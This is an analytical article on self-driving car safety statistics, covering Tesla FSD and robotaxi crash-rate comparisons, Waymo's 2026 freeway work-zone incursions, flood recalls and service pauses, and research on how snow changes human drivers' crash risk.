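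That is about 0.18 crashes per million miles for FSD, 0.45 for manually driven Teslas and 1.5 for the US average. FSD's rate is 88% lower than the US average and 60% lower than the rate for manually driven Teslas. FSD doesn't explain most of the gap between those two baselines.

### The human average Tesla uses

Tesla calculates the US average from federal estimates of miles driven and of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Tesla counts vehicles, so it avoids the crashed-vehicle error. But a car can need a tow without any airbag going off. Koopman points out that such crashes count against the average American driver but not against FSD.

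The age of the cars matters too, as it did in Swiss Re's comparison, since the average US car is more than 12 years old. Tesla's own data suggests that newer cars and FSD don't explain the whole difference. Off the highway, Teslas built before 2014, which have neither FSD nor the newer safety features, went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 505,000. That is 35% fewer collisions per mile. Their owners may drive more carefully or in safer places, or Tesla may be missing some crashes. Koopman adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

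Tesla responds that the tow-away data is the closest federal match to its own threshold, and that any such comparison needs assumptions that could push the US average up or down. It calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. I think that's right, and it makes the 88% figure hard to defend as a headline.

### How road mix creates an advantage

Crashes are less frequent per mile on highways than in cities, so a group that does more of its driving on highways looks safer. Tesla's US baseline in November 2025 was one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 other miles, or 0.67 and 1.98 per million miles.

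Suppose a driver-assistance system is exactly as safe as people on each kind of road, but people do 60% of their driving off the highway and the system does 42%.

- People: 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1.98 = 1.45 per million miles
- System: 0.58 × 0.67 + 0.42 × 1.98 = 1.22 per million miles

The system appears to have 16% fewer crashes even though it prevents none. If people used it only on highways, it would appear to have 54% fewer. Tesla's older safety reports on Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, had this problem because drivers used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways before November 2022, as Goodall (2024) notes in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*.

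Non-highway driving made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% a year earlier, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). A rising share of city driving can make FSD's overall record look worse even if the software hasn't changed.

Tesla now separates highway from other driving, which removes much of the problem. But it has no federal figures for the split, so it uses the ratio of highway to non-highway crashes among its own manually driven cars. Koopman also notes that rural state highways can be several times deadlier than interstates, and Tesla doesn't make clear where its "highway" category ends.

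The best evidence for FSD came in September 2026, when Tesla published comparisons by road type to support its application for approval in Europe. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that FSD had fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with safety features turned on: 44.7% fewer on highways, 68.8% fewer on arterials, 49.6% fewer on urban roads and 40.3% fewer on local ones.

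Differences in road mix can't explain those results unless the road categories are very coarse. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and the system can switch itself off in glare, when driving is harder for anyone. The newer data suggests some benefit from FSD with a supervising driver, though the size of the benefit is uncertain and outsiders can't rerun the numbers. Koopman concluded from the 2025 report that nothing useful could be learned about FSD's safety, which seems too strong for the newer data.

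Tesla's revisions of past figures also make its claims harder to check. In January 2023 it recalculated its old Autopilot reports, saying it had found double-counted crashes and invalid mileage. Autopilot's crash rate changed by as much as 13% in some quarters, but Goodall was more puzzled by the rate without Autopilot. For early 2021, Tesla had reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles without Autopilot when active safety features were on, and 102.2 when they were off. The revised figure for both together was 101.6, as if almost nobody used the features, although automatic braking turns itself on at the start of every drive. Tesla may have had a reason for this, but it hasn't published enough to show one, and a high crash rate for manual driving makes Autopilot look safer by comparison.

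### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). It began removing the observers on January 22, 2026. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief told investors in July that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents."

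That claim depends heavily on the word "notable." Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the crashes Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order and found three driverless crashes in each of May, June and July, nine in August and six in September. With 19 earlier crashes in cars with monitors, the total is 43. Three of the 43 caused injuries, and two of those put someone in the hospital.

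Motorhead puts the fleet's driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September, about five times the July figure. If both figures count the same thing, the robotaxis had 6 to 9 crashes in their first 380,000 miles and 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell from at least 16 per million miles to about 10. Motorhead nevertheless describes August and September as a surge.

Over the whole period, the robotaxis had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or 12 per million. This rate does not support the claim in Motorhead's title that they are less safe than people. The federal reports include crashes that no human driver would report. In one from September, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

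Teoh and colleagues estimated that human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles. Tesla's robotaxis would match that rate if about 29% of their 24 crashes were of a kind normally reported to police. Teoh and colleagues judged that 22% of the crashes companies reported through 2024 met that standard. The 2025 rule change has since removed many of the smallest crashes from company reports, so the share is probably higher now. Tesla's rate could therefore be above or below the human rate.

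Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote worker was driving the car, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Tesla's "driverless" miles therefore include both software and human driving, in proportions that haven't been published.

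Motorhead could work this out because Tesla no longer redacts the descriptions in its robotaxi reports. Koopman wrote in 2025 that no other company redacted so much. The records of crashes in customers' cars are still redacted, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) found in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

When the service opened, Tesla warned riders that it might limit or stop rides in bad weather. It did not publish a threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 2 million miles were driven in rain, which also makes the comparison harder to check.

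### Crash counts without mileage

Tesla's 24 driverless crashes are hard to interpret without mileage. They amount to 12 crashes per million miles, but the rate would have been 63 if the fleet had still been at 380,000 miles. Crash counts for customers' cars have the same problem. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, which *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) describes as a record. But the number of cars using FSD is growing quickly, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the cars were driven more or driving became more dangerous.

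Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator that regularly publishes driverless miles in enough detail for outsiders to calculate crash rates. Tesla gives totals when it chooses to, without a breakdown by city. Zoox files crash reports but, like the other companies IIHS looked at, doesn't publish its mileage.

California fills some of the gap. Chen and Shladover explain that the state requires companies to report their miles during testing, and that the CPUC collects quarterly mileage from driverless passenger services. Without these figures, they could not have calculated a rate for Cruise. But the CPUC has granted the companies' requests for heavy redactions, and the rules apply only in California, while most of the evidence on Tesla's driverless cars comes from Texas.

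## Freeways and flooded streets in 2026: conditions the record did not cover

Waymo's published mileage lets outsiders check its crash rate, but the rate describes only the kinds of driving its cars have done a lot of. Over the past year, its daily service came to include freeways, where it began carrying the public in November 2025, and streets flooded by storms in several of its cities in 2026. Its cars drove into closed work zones and standing water, and almost none of these incidents appear in the crash statistics.

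### Freeway rides and closed work zones

Waymo was the first company in the United States to offer the public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. The rides began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and Waymo later added Miami and Austin. Waymo's safety page compares the fleet with human drivers on surface streets only, so it has no benchmark for freeway driving.

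Freeways are easier to drive than city streets in some ways, since they have no cross traffic and almost no pedestrians. Tesla estimates that Americans have about a third as many major collisions per mile on highways as elsewhere. But a car at 65 mph has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 35 mph, and a driverless car that can't handle a situation on a freeway has few safe places to stop.

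Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in the Bay Area in May, according to KGO-TV's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). According to Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo said in its filings with NHTSA that the Phoenix cars had missed ramp closure signs and driven into planned work zones. Parks also reports that in the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognize the work zone or entered the closed lanes because it gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

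The Phoenix cases are harder to excuse, because a company could in principle map a planned closure before any car sets out, and the car then wouldn't need to read the sign.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee suspended freeway driving in Phoenix after the incidents there. If the suspension came in April, as the order of events suggests, the cars were still using Bay Area freeways when the next seven incidents occurred. Waymo halted freeway service everywhere on May 19 and confirmed the pause publicly two days later.

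Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. A recall is the legal process for reporting and fixing a safety defect. For a robotaxi the fix is usually new software, so the cars don't have to leave the road, and Waymo's kept carrying passengers on surface streets. On June 18 the fix was still "under development," KGO-TV reported. Freeway rides resumed in late July, after Waymo said it had updated its software and made other improvements.

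It is hard to say how often the cars got this wrong. Waymo says its fleet drives through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, the fleet would have had roughly 490,000 encounters from the start of April to May 19, so 13 errors is about one in 38,000. But most of those encounters were presumably on ordinary streets with a lane coned off. If only one in a hundred was a freeway closure, the error rate at those closures would be about one in 380.

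No human rate exists to compare with either figure. People also drive into closed work zones, particularly when drunk, but nobody counts the ones who turn around and leave.

### California's order of November 11

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

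The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless permits, responded on November 11 by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order became public on November 17. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the DMV as calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where crews were present. The DMV said they did so despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents on May 18.

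The order has no fixed end date. Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely. The DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume, and it gave no timeline when the order became public.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Route 101 encounters "did not involve any injuries or collisions." The company called them largely isolated.

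The DMV cited no other incursions from the roughly 14 weeks between the restart in late July and the Route 101 incident. The summer update didn't eliminate the problem but may have reduced it. Nobody outside the company can check that without the freeway mileage.

The exact Poisson method, used earlier to put a range around a crash rate, assumes that events are independent. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but cars running the same software can make the same mistake, as three did at one closure. If a type of failure always came in groups of three, the uncertainty in its rate would be about 1.7 times (the square root of three) what the standard calculation gives. Waymo's crash count doesn't show obvious clusters of this kind, but a work-zone fault that caused crashes would probably produce them.

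### The flood recall

The first flood failure was on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flooding that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to NHTSA, as reported by FOX Business, the defect is that the car may slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads without stopping, which could lead to a loss of control. Regulators estimated that all of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

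On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain as an interim remedy, excluding more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded higher-speed road. A final remedy was still in development when the recall became public.

Restricting where and when the cars drive was a sensible first step because it takes far less time than teaching the software to judge water depth. Like pausing service in bad weather, it also makes the fleet's later miles slightly easier than those in the human benchmark.

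A month after the interim remedy, flash floods in Atlanta caught Waymo's cars again. FOX Business, citing a local newspaper, reports that one car had to be recovered. Waymo said the water had temporarily held up a handful of others, and it paused service in the city. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports that floods had also forced pauses in Texas and Tennessee. Neither article gives a date for Atlanta's return to service.

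### San Francisco in November

On Wednesday, November 18, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Water spouted from manholes and covered two lanes of Oak Street, beside the Golden Gate Park Panhandle. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A second car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

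Waymo paused service around 11 a.m. across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Service was still down at 3 p.m. It must have resumed before Sunday, November 22, because Waymo announced another pause that day.

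That pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, before the weather arrived. Waymo cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air that brings heavy rain), unusually high tides and official safety advisories. The company said it was acting "proactively." That could be true even if Waymo had also agreed to stop, as Mayor Daniel Lurie announced, according to St. Clair (2026) in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Forecasters expected high-tide flooding through at least Thursday, which was Thanksgiving, and the announcement gave no date for restarting.

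In the April failure, a car detected water and did not stop. In November, a car stopped for water, as the recall required, and made a traffic jam worse. Stopping can be safe for the car but bad for everyone behind it. A human driver would probably have reversed, driven over the curb, or followed the gestures of somebody standing in the road.

### Harm that never becomes a crash

If a robotaxi stops in the only open lane of a flooded street without hitting anything, its operator has no crash to report. The same was true when Waymo vehicles in Texas blocked ambulances on their way to a shooting, as described in The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*. If a patient's condition worsened during the delay, that harm would appear in hospital records but not in the crash data.

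Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled one and hits another car. The same exclusion applies to human drivers, but it favors the robotaxis if they cause such crashes more often than people do. An empty car waiting in the road for help may be one of the likelier causes.

Waymo's June recall was its sixth, by Parks's count. Earlier recalls mostly dealt with low-speed collisions, for example with gates, chains and utility poles. The three most recent concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed work zones. These behaviors are dangerous, but a crash rate includes them only when they lead to a crash.

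California's new rules bar automated cars from emergency zones during a public safety incident and require any car already inside to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company whose cars break the rule can have its permit restricted or suspended. From June 1, police could also cite the company responsible for the software when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Citations and zone violations could eventually become a second safety record alongside crashes, but they would be hard to interpret without mileage and a comparison with human drivers.

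### How much driving the pauses removed

How much weather pauses improve the robotaxis' record depends on how much time they cover. For 2026, only some of the dates are public.

| Pause | Start | End | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway rides, all markets | May 19 | Late July | About 19% |
| All service, Atlanta | About May 20 | Not announced | About 2% for each week |
| All service, Bay Area | Nov. 18, about 11 a.m. | After 3 p.m., before Nov. 23 | At least 0.05% |
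| All service, Bay Area | Nov. 23, 4 a.m. | Not announced | About 1% if it ended on Thanksgiving night |

If the November 18 pause lasted until midnight and the next one until the end of Thanksgiving, the Bay Area lost about 105 hours of service, or 1.2% of the year. This assumes the cars would otherwise have run around the clock.

That share is small, and so is the resulting bias. If storms were 2.5 times as risky as dry weather, as in the earlier example, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would change by less than half a percentage point. The true effect is probably even smaller, because the city had asked people to stay home.

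The freeway figure is much larger, but the pause doesn't improve Waymo's percentage, because the published comparison excludes freeway miles. It sends passengers back onto surface streets, where trips take longer and where human drivers, at least, crash more often per mile. The published data can't show whether that made riders safer, because the answer depends on how the cars' crash rates compare on the two kinds of road.

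A cumulative figure for the whole fleet would require the start and end of every pause in each city and the miles the cars would otherwise have driven. Waymo must have these numbers. Publishing the hours would take little effort and would let outsiders replace guesses like the ones above.

### Was the safety process working?

Waymo presents pauses as a normal part of operating carefully. A spokesperson told the Miami Herald in May that the company makes "proactive decisions including temporarily pausing aspects of our service" as part of its commitment to riders and neighbors. Its actions give that some support. Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain on the day of the April flood incident, stopped freeway rides in states where no regulator had ordered it to, and shut down Bay Area service before the Thanksgiving storm arrived. Nobody can do the same with human drivers, by taking every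 motorist who misjudges a flooded underpass off the road or correcting the habit in all of them with one update.

Critics say Waymo learned where its software failed by running it on public roads, which exposed road crews and other drivers to its mistakes. The DMV's order is the strongest support for this criticism, because it came after one round of restrictions and fixes had failed to stop the incursions. Meanwhile, Waymo continued to expand. In August, CPUC (2026) responded to Waymo's request for approval of a new vehicle, the Ojai, and a passenger safety plan covering more of Northern and Southern California.

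Some learning on public roads is unavoidable because no test program will produce every combination of cones, signs and parked machinery. The first case of a fault can fairly count as a surprise, but it is harder to say that of the thirteenth. The order of events suggests that Waymo treated the Phoenix failures as a local problem for too long, given that its cars elsewhere presumably ran much the same software.

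Waymo has also cited its crash rate in response to questions like this, and the press sometimes misreports the figure. In its May report, the Miami Herald wrote that the fleet had 13 times fewer "injury-causing collisions" than human drivers. That number fits the 92% reduction in *serious* injury crashes that Waymo was publishing at the time. The reduction for all injury crashes was 82%, or between five and six times fewer.

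Even the correct figure is a poor answer to the DMV, because the 13 spring incursions could hardly have changed it. If every one of them had injured someone, and Waymo had counted them all in its comparison, it would have had 195 injury crashes through June instead of 182, against about 1,023 expected for human drivers. Its reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Only the count of serious injuries would have changed enough to be a clear warning. Thirteen more would have raised it from 3 to 16, against an expected 58, and cut the reduction from 95% to 72%.

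The published accounts of the 13 incursions describe no injuries, the car in the April flood was empty, and the November stalls mostly delayed other people. Good design may be part of the reason, since a car that slows down when it is unsure gives a road worker more time to move. Luck may also have played a part, and 13 incursions are too few to tell how much each contributed. If one incursion in 20 injured somebody, the chance of seeing no injuries in 13 would still be about 50%.

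These failures came from parts of the operating domain that Waymo's crash rate on city streets barely covers or leaves out, so the rate did not predict them and they cast little doubt on it. The cars were allowed on those freeways and, until the water rose, on those streets.

Waymo can collect some of the missing freeway evidence without putting passengers at risk. According to Potter, it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. When a specialist has to take over because the car is heading for a row of cones, Waymo can record the same software error that an incursion would have revealed, before the car reaches the crew.

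## How snow changes crash rates for human drivers

A winter comparison would first need to establish how often people crash in snow. Because nobody records how many miles people drive in each kind of weather, researchers compare snowy days or hours with dry ones in the same place and season. They mostly find that snow brings many more minor crashes, somewhat more injuries and hardly any more deaths.

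### Matching a snowstorm with a dry morning

Black and Mote (2015) did one of the more detailed American studies, a chapter of *Winter Precipitation Hazards in the United States*. They used hourly records from airport weather stations in 13 US cities, mostly from the late 1990s to 2010, and police crash records for the surrounding counties. They paired each spell of snow, sleet or freezing rain with the same hours one week earlier or later, when nothing was falling. For example, they would compare a storm from 7 to 10 on a Monday morning with a dry Monday morning, so that both periods included the same rush hour.

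For each pair they calculated the relative risk as an odds ratio:

relative risk = (A ÷ C) ÷ (B ÷ D)

A is the number of crashes in the snowy hours and B the number in the dry ones. C and D are the trips or driving maneuvers that ended safely in each period. Nobody counts those, so Black and Mote set both to 1 million. With 24 crashes in the snowy hours and 20 in the dry ones, the relative risk is (24 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (20 ÷ 1,000,000), or 1.2, which means 20% more crashes in the snowy hours.

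They then averaged the logarithms of the ratios, giving each pair a weight of 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D). This sensibly gives more weight to pairs with more crashes, but it also favors pairs whose two counts are close. A pair with six crashes against six gets a weight of 3, while a pair with nine against three gets only 2.25. This pulls the average toward 1, so the study probably understates the effect of snow.

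Roads may also have been icy during some of the dry hours, when nothing was falling. In Duluth in January, ice could easily have been left from the week before, so this method can count some snow miles as normal driving.

### Crashes, injuries and deaths

In *Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities*, Eisenberg and Warner (2005) analyzed crashes by state and day. They linked daily weather records to 1.4 million fatal crashes from 1975 to 2000 in every state except Alaska and Hawaii, and to 36.4 million less severe crashes in 17 states during the 1990s. They then used regression to estimate how many more crashes happen on a snow day than on a comparable dry day. Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled 34 studies in a meta-analysis, which Black and Mote summarize.

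| Study | What it compares | Damage-only crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg and Warner | Snow days with dry days, US states | +45% | +23% | −7% |
| Black and Mote | Hours of snow, sleet or freezing rain with dry hours, 13 cities | +19% | +13% | 0% |
| Qiu and Nixon | Snowfall with dry weather, 34 studies | +84% (all crashes) | +75% | +9%, after allowing for lower traffic |

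The effects vary a lot in size, but in every row minor crashes rise most and fatal crashes least. Some places show much larger effects. In Iowa, radar records matched with more than 600,000 crashes from 2002 to 2012 give a relative risk as high as 3.7 for frozen precipitation and as low as 1.1 for rain.

### Fewer cars on the road

Fewer people drive in a snowstorm than on a dry day, so C should be smaller than D rather than equal to it, as in the example above. A study of freeways by Knapp and colleagues found that snow cut traffic by 29% on average, with a range of 7% to 56%. If traffic falls by 29% in the example, C drops to 710,000 and the relative risk rises from 1.2 to 1.69. This means the risk for each driver still on the road is 69% higher than on a dry day, though the number of crashes is only 20% higher.

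Black and Mote had no traffic counts for their cities, so they adjusted their results using Knapp's average traffic reduction of 29%. Dividing every figure by 0.71 gives a relative risk per mile of about 1.68 for damage-only crashes, 1.59 for injury crashes and 1.41 for fatal ones. Using Knapp's full range of reductions, the injury figure could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.56.

When Eisenberg and Warner also adjusted for traffic, their 7% fall in fatal crashes became an 18% rise in the fatal crash rate, which implies that traffic dropped by about 21%. The same drop would turn their injury figure of 1.23 into about 1.56, close to the 1.59 for the 13 cities. The two studies used different data, so the agreement is encouraging, although both traffic corrections are rough. In the earlier example of an invented snowy city, people crashed twice as often in snow, which now looks slightly high for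 injury crashes in ordinary snowfall.

Freeway traffic is an imperfect guide to city streets. The Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* gives a 15% to 30% drop in traffic on arterial roads, depending on the weather and the time of day. If traffic in the 13 cities fell by that much, the injury risk per mile would be 1.3 to 1.6 times the dry rate.

*Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* reports that Khattak and colleagues found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometers (9.4 per million miles) during snowstorms on US interstates, compared with 0.41 (0.7 per million miles) in clear weather, a 14-fold difference. These rates would be a poor benchmark for a taxi in downtown Minneapolis because they cover storms on fast roads, where the clear-weather rate is very low. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't apply a city-street figure to freeways in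 winter.

All these studies count crashes, but a comparison with a robotaxi fleet needs the rate at which human-driven vehicles crash. Snow adds more single-vehicle crashes than multiple-vehicle ones, so the average crash in snow probably involves fewer vehicles. If the average fell from 1.8 vehicles to 1.6, a relative risk of 1.68 for crashes would be only 1.49 for crashed vehicles. Using the crash figure would then overstate how much snow raises human drivers' risk.

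### Why deaths rise so little

Eisenberg said in HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers* that people drive much more slowly in snow, so their crashes do less harm, and that fewer people drive at all.

Slowing down on snow prevents deaths better than it prevents crashes. According to FHWA, speeds on snowy or slushy arterials fall by 30% to 40%. Suppose that snow also cuts the tires' grip to a third. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so a driver who slows by 35% needs 3 × 0.65² = 1.27 times the dry distance to stop, and will still crash more often. But the energy of a crash is also proportional to the square of the speed, so it is 58% lower.

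State records show the same pattern. The table lists crashes by road surface, using data from the Minnesota Office of Traffic Safety's *Minnesota Motor Vehicle Crash Facts 2023* (2025).

| Road surface | Damage-only crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 32,116 | 12,863 | 294 |
| Snow | 4,591 | 963 | 8 |
| Ice or frost | 4,983 | 1,267 | 20 |
| All surfaces | 47,138 | 17,242 | 364 |

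Snow and ice account for 20% of damage-only crashes, 13% of injury crashes and 8% of fatal ones. To turn these shares into risks, we would need to know how much of their driving Minnesotans do on snow and ice. If it were 10%, the damage-only crash rate on snow and ice would be 2.3 times the rate on other surfaces and the injury rate 1.3 times, while the fatal rate would be a quarter lower. If it were 5%, the fatal rate would be higher than on other surfaces.

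Minnesota had almost no snow in the winter of 2023–24, which made it a rough natural experiment. CBS News' *What's behind the surge in Minnesota's fatal crashes this year?* (2024) reported 50 fatal crashes in the first 58 days of 2024, 18 more than in the same period of the previous, very snowy winter. A State Patrol lieutenant said people were driving as they do in summer. But with counts this small, a difference of 18 is only slightly larger than chance would often produce.

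Black and Mote found no change in deaths across 13 cities, but this result is less certain than their interval suggests. They give a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.04 for the relative risk, but with only 460 deaths in the winter hours and about as many in the dry hours, chance alone should leave a margin of roughly 13% either way. Their interval is probably too narrow because most pairs of winter and dry periods had no deaths in either period. The formula doesn't work when a count is zero, so the researchers probably filled in a small number, which made each empty pair count as a ratio of exactly 1.

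However, NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina, describes a radar-based US study in which falling precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash by 34%. The increase was 74% in the Northern Rockies, and the risk was higher in winter months. The study combines rain with snow, and people slow down less in rain, so it doesn't directly contradict the snow studies. Drifting snow also seems to be an exception to the rule that winter crashes are mild, since it was associated with a higher risk of death on Ontario's highways.

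The evidence suggests that a snowy day has about as many fatal crashes as a dry one, or slightly fewer, but that each mile driven is somewhat more dangerous. The estimates that account for traffic put the increase per mile at 9%, 18% and 41%. A robotaxi operator that drove as many miles on snowy days as on dry ones would need to use the rate per mile.

### The first snowfall

Eisenberg and Warner found a higher death rate on the first snowy day of the year than on later ones, with a rate ratio of 1.14 overall and 1.34 for elderly drivers. Eisenberg suggested that people may need a couple of snowfalls before they start to drive less.

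The effect is less clear in the 13 cities. The first three winter events of the season raised crashes by 22% and later ones by 19%, a difference that chance could explain. Atlanta drivers did significantly worse in the first three events, but Cincinnati drivers did significantly worse in the later ones. Black and Mote suggest that people may begin the season very cautiously and then relax.

If the first-snow effect is real, a company that parked its cars for the first storm and then resumed would skip the day when human drivers are probably at their worst. Comparing its crash rate with a human average for the whole winter, which includes that day, would slightly favor the company.

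### Ice and heavy snow

Black and Mote expected ice to be riskier than snow but found a relative risk of 1.17 for both. However, their ice category combined sleet with freezing rain, and they classed any hour with both snow and ice as snow. An analysis of Kansas crash records from 1995 to 2014 separated sleet from freezing rain and used more precise start and end times for each kind of precipitation. For damage-only crashes, freezing rain was significantly riskier than snow, and snow was riskier than rain. Sleet fell somewhere in between. People may also avoid driving in freezing rain more than in snow, in which case the crash counts understate its extra danger per mile.

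Snowfall intensity has a more consistent effect. Crashes rose by 34% in the heaviest tenth of winter hours, compared with 17% in lighter precipitation. The gap in risk per mile is wider, because FHWA estimates that freeway traffic falls by 5% to 10% in light rain or snow and by 30% to 44% in heavy snow. If those figures applied to the 13 cities, the risk per mile would be 1.2 to 1.3 times the dry rate in light snow and 1.9 to 2.4 times in heavy snow. The earlier example of a robotaxi that parks in heavy snow assumed a wider gap, so the real distortion is probably smaller than the 25% in that example.

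Time of day makes a smaller difference. Snow and ice raised crashes by 22% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by 13% between midnight and 6 a.m. The evening figure is relevant to Waymo, whose cars have done an unusually large share of their driving at night, at least in San Francisco.

### Cities that are used to snow

The data only partly supports the idea that drivers in snowy cities cope better with snow. Buffalo had more than 640 hours of winter precipitation a year, the most of any city in the sample, and one of the smallest increases in crashes. The largest increase was 41%, in the Illinois suburbs of St. Louis, followed by 27% in Cincinnati. Black and Mote suggest that these places get enough snow for people to keep driving in it but too little for them to get good at it.

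Minneapolis, Duluth and Cleveland don't fit that explanation, because they have 416 to 560 winter hours a year and their increases were above the average for the 13 cities. A study of 23 Canadian cities also found that drivers didn't get safer in conditions they often drove in. In Chicago and New York, where the increases were small, some people may take the train when it snows.

Of the 13 cities, only Atlanta has driverless miles in Waymo's published comparison. Winter precipitation there had no clear effect on afternoon crashes but raised crashes by 58% between midnight and 6 a.m. Atlantans may stay home when they can see the snow, but the data can't show why the two periods differ.

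Big cities have fewer deaths from winter-weather crashes than the size and ages of their populations would suggest. *Winter Precipitation Hazards in the United States* maps these deaths by county from 1975 to 2011 and shows fewer than expected in Minneapolis–St. Paul, Chicago and the urban counties of Colorado's Front Range, which includes Denver. The counties around those urban counties have high death rates. Slower traffic from congestion, better plowing and public transit could all contribute to the cities' lower death rates. A death-rate benchmark for Denver robotaxis based on all of Colorado would probably be too high.

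The public crash figures for Detroit are monthly counts. In Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Wayne County 2024 Traffic Crash Data & 2020-2024 5-Year Trends* (2025), December to February account for 25% of the days from 2021 to 2024, but 23% of the crashes and 19% of the fatal crashes in the county, which includes Detroit. These monthly totals can't isolate the effect of snow, because winter months include dry hours and people may drive less in the cold. Researchers match individual hours for this reason.

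### Which crashes snow adds

In the Kansas records, snow, sleet and freezing rain raised the risk of single-vehicle crashes more than the risk of multiple-vehicle crashes, while rain did the opposite. The difference was greatest on weekday mornings, when people may be driving to work on roads that crews haven't finished clearing.

During a storm in March 2026, Minnesota state troopers dealt with 651 vehicles off the road, 464 property damage crashes, 46 spinouts, 40 injury crashes and 1 fatal crash over three days, according to FOX 9's *Winter storm leads to 464 crashes, 651 vehicles off the road*. The troopers listed the vehicles off the road separately from the crashes, so a benchmark built from crash files may leave out many cars that slid into a ditch without much damage. A fair comparison would have to treat robotaxis in ditches the same way.

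Waymo's advantage over human drivers on city streets is largest in single-vehicle crashes, with 97% fewer injury crashes. If that reduction held in snow, Waymo's overall advantage would grow in winter, because single-vehicle crashes would make up more of the human total. There is good reason to doubt that it would hold, since drivers who hit a pole on dry streets are often drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, but on ice even a sober, attentive driver can leave the road. A robotaxi could still do better than human drivers if it estimated the road's grip correctly and slowed down every time.

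Waymo's reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%, mostly because other drivers hit its cars from behind. Longer stopping distances should make these rear-end collisions more common in snow, and a robotaxi that stops early and gently could still be hit by a car that can't stop. The Kansas result suggests that multiple-vehicle crashes rise less in snow than single-vehicle ones, but it doesn't separate rear-end crashes from the rest.

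### Official winter figures

Police reported about 131,700 crashes during snow or sleet in the United States in 2024, including 365 fatal crashes and about 24,400 injury crashes, according to NHTSA's *Winter Weather Driving Tips*. FHWA counts people instead of crashes and includes hail and freezing rain. Its yearly averages for 2019 to 2023 are 407 people killed and 34,206 injured. It estimates that freezing precipitation is present in about 2% of US crashes and 1% of road deaths.

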